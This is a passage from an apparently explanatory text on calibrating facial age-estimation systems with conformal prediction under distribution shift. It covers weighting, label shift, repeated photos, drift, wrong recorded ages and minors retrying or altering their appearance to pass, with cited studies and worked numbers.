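Weighting also makes a calibration set less informative. If 800 of 1,000 calibration faces have a weight of 0.25 and 200 have a weight of 4, the 200 carry 80% of the total weight. The set is then about as informative as 308 equally weighted faces, by the usual formula that divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares.

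### Estimating weights for photographs

A developer can measure how many customers' pictures are well lit, but almost no exact picture occurs twice, so the developer can't use counts to work out how much more common a picture is among customers than in the calibration data.

A common way to estimate the weights is to train a classifier to distinguish customers' pictures from calibration pictures, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from a customer, that picture's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The weights only need to be correct up to a constant factor.

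This weighting works badly if the classifier separates the two sets of pictures too well. Calibration pictures from an office webcam and selfies from a phone differ in resolution and compression, so a network could tell them apart almost every time. A selfie might then get a weight of 100. With 800 calibration faces whose weights average 1, the customer's share of the total would be 100/900, or 11%. The running sum could never reach 90% of the total, so the interval would be infinitely wide. This can happen even if the resolution has no effect on the age estimates.

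The developer can instead base the weights on a few measurements that are likely to affect the errors, such as brightness, blur and the angle of the head. This assumes that pictures with the same measurements have the same distribution of ages and errors in the calibration data as among the people checked. If phones also apply a smoothing filter that makes people look younger, the assumption fails, and the weights can't correct for the filter.

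Errors in the weights cause errors in the margin. If the operator in the example thinks that half of the customers' pictures are well lit, when only 20% are, the margin is 6.4 years instead of 7.4 and coverage is 85%. Weighting can't correct for a kind of picture that is missing from the calibration set. If all the calibration faces are well lit, they provide no information about errors on poorly lit ones.

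A model's own uncertainty estimate may not reveal the problem either. In *Disentangling Model and Human Data Uncertainty in Apparent Facial Age Estimation*, Foitos, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) trained networks to predict apparent age and the uncertainty of each prediction. When they moved from their original dataset, APPA-REAL, to UTKFace, the mean absolute error of two of their three methods rose from about 8 to 16 years, but the estimated uncertainty hardly changed. The third method's error rose from about 10 to 30 years while its estimated uncertainty fell.

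Foitos and colleagues see a slight rise in one component of the uncertainty as a sign that it reflects the loss of accuracy, but the rise is too small to compensate for errors that have doubled. If a normalised score used these uncertainties and kept its old calibration, the intervals would stay about as wide as before. At that width, doubling errors that follow a bell curve would reduce coverage from 90% to about 59%.

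### A different mix of ages

Suppose a lower bound on age is too high for 4% of adults and 12% of minors. In a shop where one customer in eight is a minor, the bound is too high for 7/8 × 4% + 1/8 × 12% = 5% of customers. On a gaming website where half the visitors are minors, it is too high for 8% of visitors.

This is called label shift. The mix of ages changes, but the distribution of faces at each age stays the same. Weighting by pictures doesn't correct for it, because the mix of ages among people who look alike changes too. Suppose 20% of the shop's customers with an estimated age of 20 are minors. On the gaming website the odds of being a minor are seven times as high, so 64% of the visitors with that estimate are minors.

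Calibration by true age needs no correction when the mix of ages changes, as long as faces at each age are unchanged, because it compares a 17-year-old customer only with people in the calibration set from the same age band. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that coverage at every label implies coverage under any label shift, but that the prediction sets will be very large unless the calibration set has many people with each label.

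They also give a weighted method for a known change in the age mix. In the example, each calibration minor gets a weight of 0.5/0.125 = 4 and each adult gets 0.5/0.875 ≈ 0.57. The customer's own weight depends on their true age, which the operator doesn't know, so the method tests each possible age with the weight a customer of that age would have. It guarantees only marginal coverage for the new mix, not coverage for minors in particular. Because this guarantee is weaker, the intervals can be narrower than those from calibrating by age.

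The operator also has to know the new mix. It can estimate the share of minors from the model's output and known error rates. Suppose the model estimates that 80% of minors and 5% of adults are under 18, and 20% of a website's visitors get an estimate under 18. If p is the share of minors, then 0.80p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.20, which gives p = 20%. This again assumes that faces at each age are unchanged.

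A different mix of ages within a band can still raise the error rate. Suppose a rule accepts 6% of 16-year-olds and 15% of 17-year-olds, and the developer calibrates them as one band with equal numbers of each. The band's false acceptance rate is 10.5%. If nine in ten of the 16- and 17-year-olds on the website are 17, the rate rises to 14.1%.

Faces at a given age may also differ from those in the calibration data, because the 17-year-olds who try to buy alcohol are not a random sample of 17-year-olds. Those who look older are more likely to succeed and may be more likely to try. In the earlier New York example, a cut-off of 21.0 accepted 15% of 17-year-olds, whose estimates averaged 18.4. If those who try get estimates a year higher on average, 26% of them pass. Calibrating by age can't prevent this if the developer recruits its 17-year-olds through schools.

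### A model trained on other ages

A developer can train a model on one population and calibrate it on another without losing coverage, as long as the calibration people are exchangeable with the customers. The intervals may then be much wider.

In *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction*, Ashouritaklimi, Cortinovis and Caron (2026) tested this on UTKFace. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on people aged 18 to 50. They then calibrated and tested it on other people in that age range, and separately on people over 50. The target coverage was 90%. The results are averages over 300 trials, with 2,380 calibration faces for the 18 to 50 group and 3,387 for the over-50 group.

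| Ages in calibration and testing | Score | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–50 | Absolute error | 90.0% | 3.02 |
| 18–50 | Distance from the average error | 90.0% | 3.03 |
| Over 50 | Absolute error | 90.1% | 7.69 |
| Over 50 | Distance from the average error | 90.0% | 2.39 |

The widths are probably in rescaled units, not years, because intervals 3.02 years wide would require a model far more accurate than the best in NIST's tests.

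With the absolute error as the score, the intervals were about two and a half times as wide for people over 50. A model trained on nobody over 50 underestimates nearly all of their ages, so a symmetric margin has to be large enough to reach the true ages. Conformalized quantile regression hardly helped, with a width of 7.11.

The other score in the table first subtracts the average signed error for the people in the calibration data. If the model underestimates everyone's age by about 25 years, for example, the interval moves up by 25 years and only has to cover the remaining variation. This correction made the intervals for people over 50 even narrower than those for the younger group.

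With very few calibration faces, the average error is unreliable. With five calibration faces aged 18 to 50 and a coverage target of 83%, subtracting the average error widened the intervals from 2.83 to 3.28. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues therefore propose a score that subtracts only part of the average when it is small enough to be noise. One version gave a width of 3.07 in this case and 2.39 for people over 50 with the full calibration set.

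In the experiment, the calibration and test faces always came from the same age range, so the results don't show what happens when the ranges differ. The interval widths allow a rough estimate. If the errors on people over 50 follow a bell curve, the margin for ages 18 to 50 would contain the true age of only about 3% of them.

### Several photographs of one person

If some pictures of a person are in the training set and others are in the calibration set, the margin can be too narrow, as may have happened with IMDB-WIKI. The developer therefore has to split the data by identity, so that all of a person's pictures go into the same set.

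In *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems*, Athar, Koner and colleagues (2026) split 1.75 million pictures of 716,846 people from Aadhaar, India's national identity system, so that no person appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. Splitting by person requires identity labels, which public collections often lack. For UTKFace, for instance, Athar and colleagues list the number of people as not available. Researchers who split UTKFace at random can't easily rule out that the same person appears in more than one set.

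The other problem is that pictures of one person tend to have similar errors, so a calibration set can contain less information than its size suggests. Suppose a developer has 1,000 pictures of 250 people, four of each, and whether the error exceeds the margin has a correlation of 0.8 between pictures of the same person. The set then gives about as much information as 1,000/(1 + 3 × 0.8) = 294 independent pictures. Coverage would be between about 86% and 93% for 95% of such calibration sets, compared with 88% to 92% if the 1,000 pictures were of different people.

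The simplest remedy is to choose one picture of each person at random and set n to 250 in the formula. The rank proof then applies to a customer who supplies one picture. Without this step, people with many pictures, such as frequent travellers in NIST's border collection, have more influence on the margin than people with only one.

Returning customers cause a similar problem. An operator may measure 90% coverage over all checks, but the intervals can miss for the same people each time. If the model estimates a 17-year-old's age as 26 today, it will probably give a similar estimate tomorrow. To find out how many minors get in, an operator has to count each minor once.

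### Drift over time

Customers and their cameras change gradually. A phone maker may alter its image processing, or an advertising campaign may bring in younger visitors. A new version of the age estimator is a more abrupt change, and the developer has to recalculate the margin because the old scores came from a different model.

For gradual changes, the developer can give recent calibration faces more weight than old ones. Unlike the weights for covariate shift, these depend only on when the developer collected each face, not on the picture or the age. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a bound on how much coverage can be lost:

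coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ wᵢ × dᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of calibration person i. The developer fixes the weights in advance. They add up to 1 with the customer's own weight included, and none is larger than the customer's. The total variation distance dᵢ is the most that swapping person i and the customer in the data could change the probability of any event. If the people are exchangeable, swapping them changes no probabilities, so every dᵢ is zero.

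Suppose a developer collected 200 faces in each of the past five months, and dᵢ is 2% for last month's faces, 4% for those from the month before, and so on up to 10%. With equal weights, dᵢ averages 6%, so a 90% interval has at least 84% coverage. If the weight halves with each month of age, the weighted average is 3.7% and coverage is at least 86.3%. However, this weighting reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 faces to about 560, so coverage varies more from one calibration set to another.

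The bound holds for any kind of change but can be very pessimistic. If every phone starts adding an invisible mark to its pictures, new pictures can always be told apart from old ones, so dᵢ is close to 1 even though the age estimates may be the same. The proof also works with distances between the scores instead of the pictures, and these distances may be much smaller. Either way, an operator can't calculate the distances without knowing how the data have changed, so the bound is more useful for choosing weights than for certifying a system.

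### Adjusting the margin after each customer

If the operator learns each customer's true age after the check, it can correct the margin as it goes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α with a value that changes from customer to customer:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the interval for customer t missed the true age and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With a target α of 10% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.9 percentage points, which widens the next interval. A hit raises αₜ by 0.1 points. One miss therefore cancels nine hits, so αₜ stays level on average when 10% of intervals miss.

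Adding up the changes over T customers gives:

average miss rate − α = (α₁ − αₜ₊₁ at t = T) / (γ × T)

The difference on the right can't grow much beyond 1. If αₜ falls below zero, the operator reports every possible age, so the interval can't miss and αₜ rises again. If αₜ exceeds 1, the operator reports no age, which counts as a miss and brings αₜ back down. If γ = 0.01 and αₜ starts at 10%, the miss rate over 10,000 customers is within 0.91 percentage points of the target.

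This result does not require exchangeability, but it applies only to average coverage over time. A month with far too many misses followed by a month of intervals from 0 to 110 years could satisfy it. It also averages over customers of all ages, so the intervals could miss the true ages of most minors throughout.

A bigger difficulty is that an age-check operator usually learns the true ages only of the customers it refers, because they show a document. Suppose it uses a 95% lower bound, accepts 600 of 1,000 customers and refers the other 400. The bound is above the true age for 48 of the accepted customers and two of the referred ones, so the true miss rate is 5%, as intended. The operator sees only the two misses among the 400 referrals, a rate of 0.5%. The update rule would then reduce the margin, so the operator would accept more people and see fewer documents.

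The miss rate among referrals is low because the operator refers only people whose lower bound is below 18. An adult's bound in this group therefore can't be higher than their true age, so only minors can count as misses. The operator has not accepted any of these people, so the feedback never includes false acceptances, the error that matters most.

To correct this, the operator can ask a random sample of accepted customers for a document. If it checks one in 50, each checked customer counts 50 times in the estimated miss rate. This works only if the people in the sample comply, and a minor who has been accepted has a good reason to leave instead. Suppose the operator checks 1,000 accepted customers, of whom 970 prove that they are adults, 10 turn out to be minors and 20 leave. The estimated share of minors among accepted customers is between 1% and 3%, depending on how many of the 20 who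 left were minors.

The developer can regularly photograph a panel of people with known ages, using the phones customers currently use. This gives unbiased feedback about the panel, but the panel may not look or behave like the customers.

### Wrong ages in the calibration set

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage of whatever number the calibration set records as a person's age. In APPA-REAL, which has both true and apparent ages, the apparent age is the average of about 38 people's guesses. Collecting more guesses makes the average more precise, but doesn't bring it closer to the true age of someone who looks older than they are.

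Athar and colleagues tested one of their models against both the true and apparent ages in APPA-REAL. Its mean absolute error was 4.75 years for true age and 4.22 for apparent age. If the errors follow bell curves centred on zero, a margin around each prediction that contains 90% of the apparent ages would contain only about 86% of the true ages.

Official records can be wrong too. The Aadhaar study was designed to find people who had declared a false date of birth. The model, SwinAge, estimates age from the enrolment photograph. The software flags the case for an official if the estimate and the declared age are on opposite sides of a legal limit by more than a set margin.

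On 283,515 test pictures, SwinAge had a mean absolute error of 2.94 years. The recorded ages in both training and testing came from declared dates of birth, so this figure measures how closely the estimates agree with the records, as Athar and colleagues say. If a girl of 16 has declared that she is 19 and the model estimates 16, that correct estimate counts as a three-year error.

The same applies to the error rates at the age limit. With a cut-off of 18, SwinAge put 5.67% of declared minors at 18 or over and 2.35% of declared adults under 18. Some of those declared adults may really be minors, but the data can't show how many. During training, Athar and colleagues gradually reduced the influence of very large errors, which may come from wrong records. That can improve the estimates, but a developer who calibrated on the same records would still compute scores from any wrong ages in them.

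Errors in recorded ages can reduce the guaranteed average coverage by at most the share of records that are wrong, because an interval can miss the true age only if it misses the recorded age or the record is wrong. If 3% of records are wrong, a 90% interval for recorded age contains the true age at least 87% of the time, assuming the calibration people and customers are otherwise exchangeable. Random mistakes may reduce coverage by less, because they tend to make the scores larger and the intervals wider.

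False age declarations usually favour the person making them. Athar and colleagues cite a government audit that found 57,394 people under 60 receiving old-age pensions in India. Where the age limit is 18, minors have an incentive to declare that they are adults, and those who do are missing from the group on which a developer would calibrate.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 people aged 17 are wrongly recorded as adults, and all 50 look old enough to pass the check. A developer who calibrates on the remaining 950 and allows 5% of them to pass would let in about 48. The other 50 would also pass, making about 98 of the 1,000, a false acceptance rate of 9.8%.

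Athar and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by the source of the date of birth, and comparing a person's own records over time. Calibration works best with only ages backed by a reliable document, such as a birth certificate issued soon after birth. This assumes that people with such documents have similar faces and age-estimation errors to people without them.

### People who try to pass

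Customers can also retry the check after failing it. If a rule accepts 5% of minors on each try and tries are independent, a minor has a 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6% chance of passing at least once in five tries.

Tries by the same person are not independent, because the model consistently gives some faces higher estimates than others of the same age. Suppose the estimates for 17-year-olds follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 2.0 years between people, 1.5 years between pictures of the same person, and 2.5 years overall. A cut-off that accepts 5% of 17-year-olds on one try accepts about 14.5% within five tries.

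The developer can account for repeated tries by calibrating on whole sessions. It asks each calibration minor to make five tries and uses the highest estimate as the score. In the example, this raises the cut-off by about 1.3 years and brings the false acceptance rate back to 5%. The operator then has to enforce the limit of five tries, even when someone opens a new account or switches devices. The calibration minors also have to try as hard to pass as real customers do, for example by looking for better light after each refusal.

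Some minors change their appearance. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, found that the average share of underage faces that seven models correctly placed under 13 fell from 87.9% to 71.2% in the worst condition tested.

A developer could include altered faces in the calibration set, but would have to guess which alterations people will use and how often. New York and Meta's settlement both leave circumvention out of their false acceptance rates, so a system can meet those limits without being tested on altered faces. Even a good guess can become outdated once the check is in use, because minors can find out which changes work and tell their friends. A higher cut-off also gives those who used to pass on the first try a reason to experiment. The developer therefore has to repeat the calibration with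 people who know how the current check works and want to get past it.
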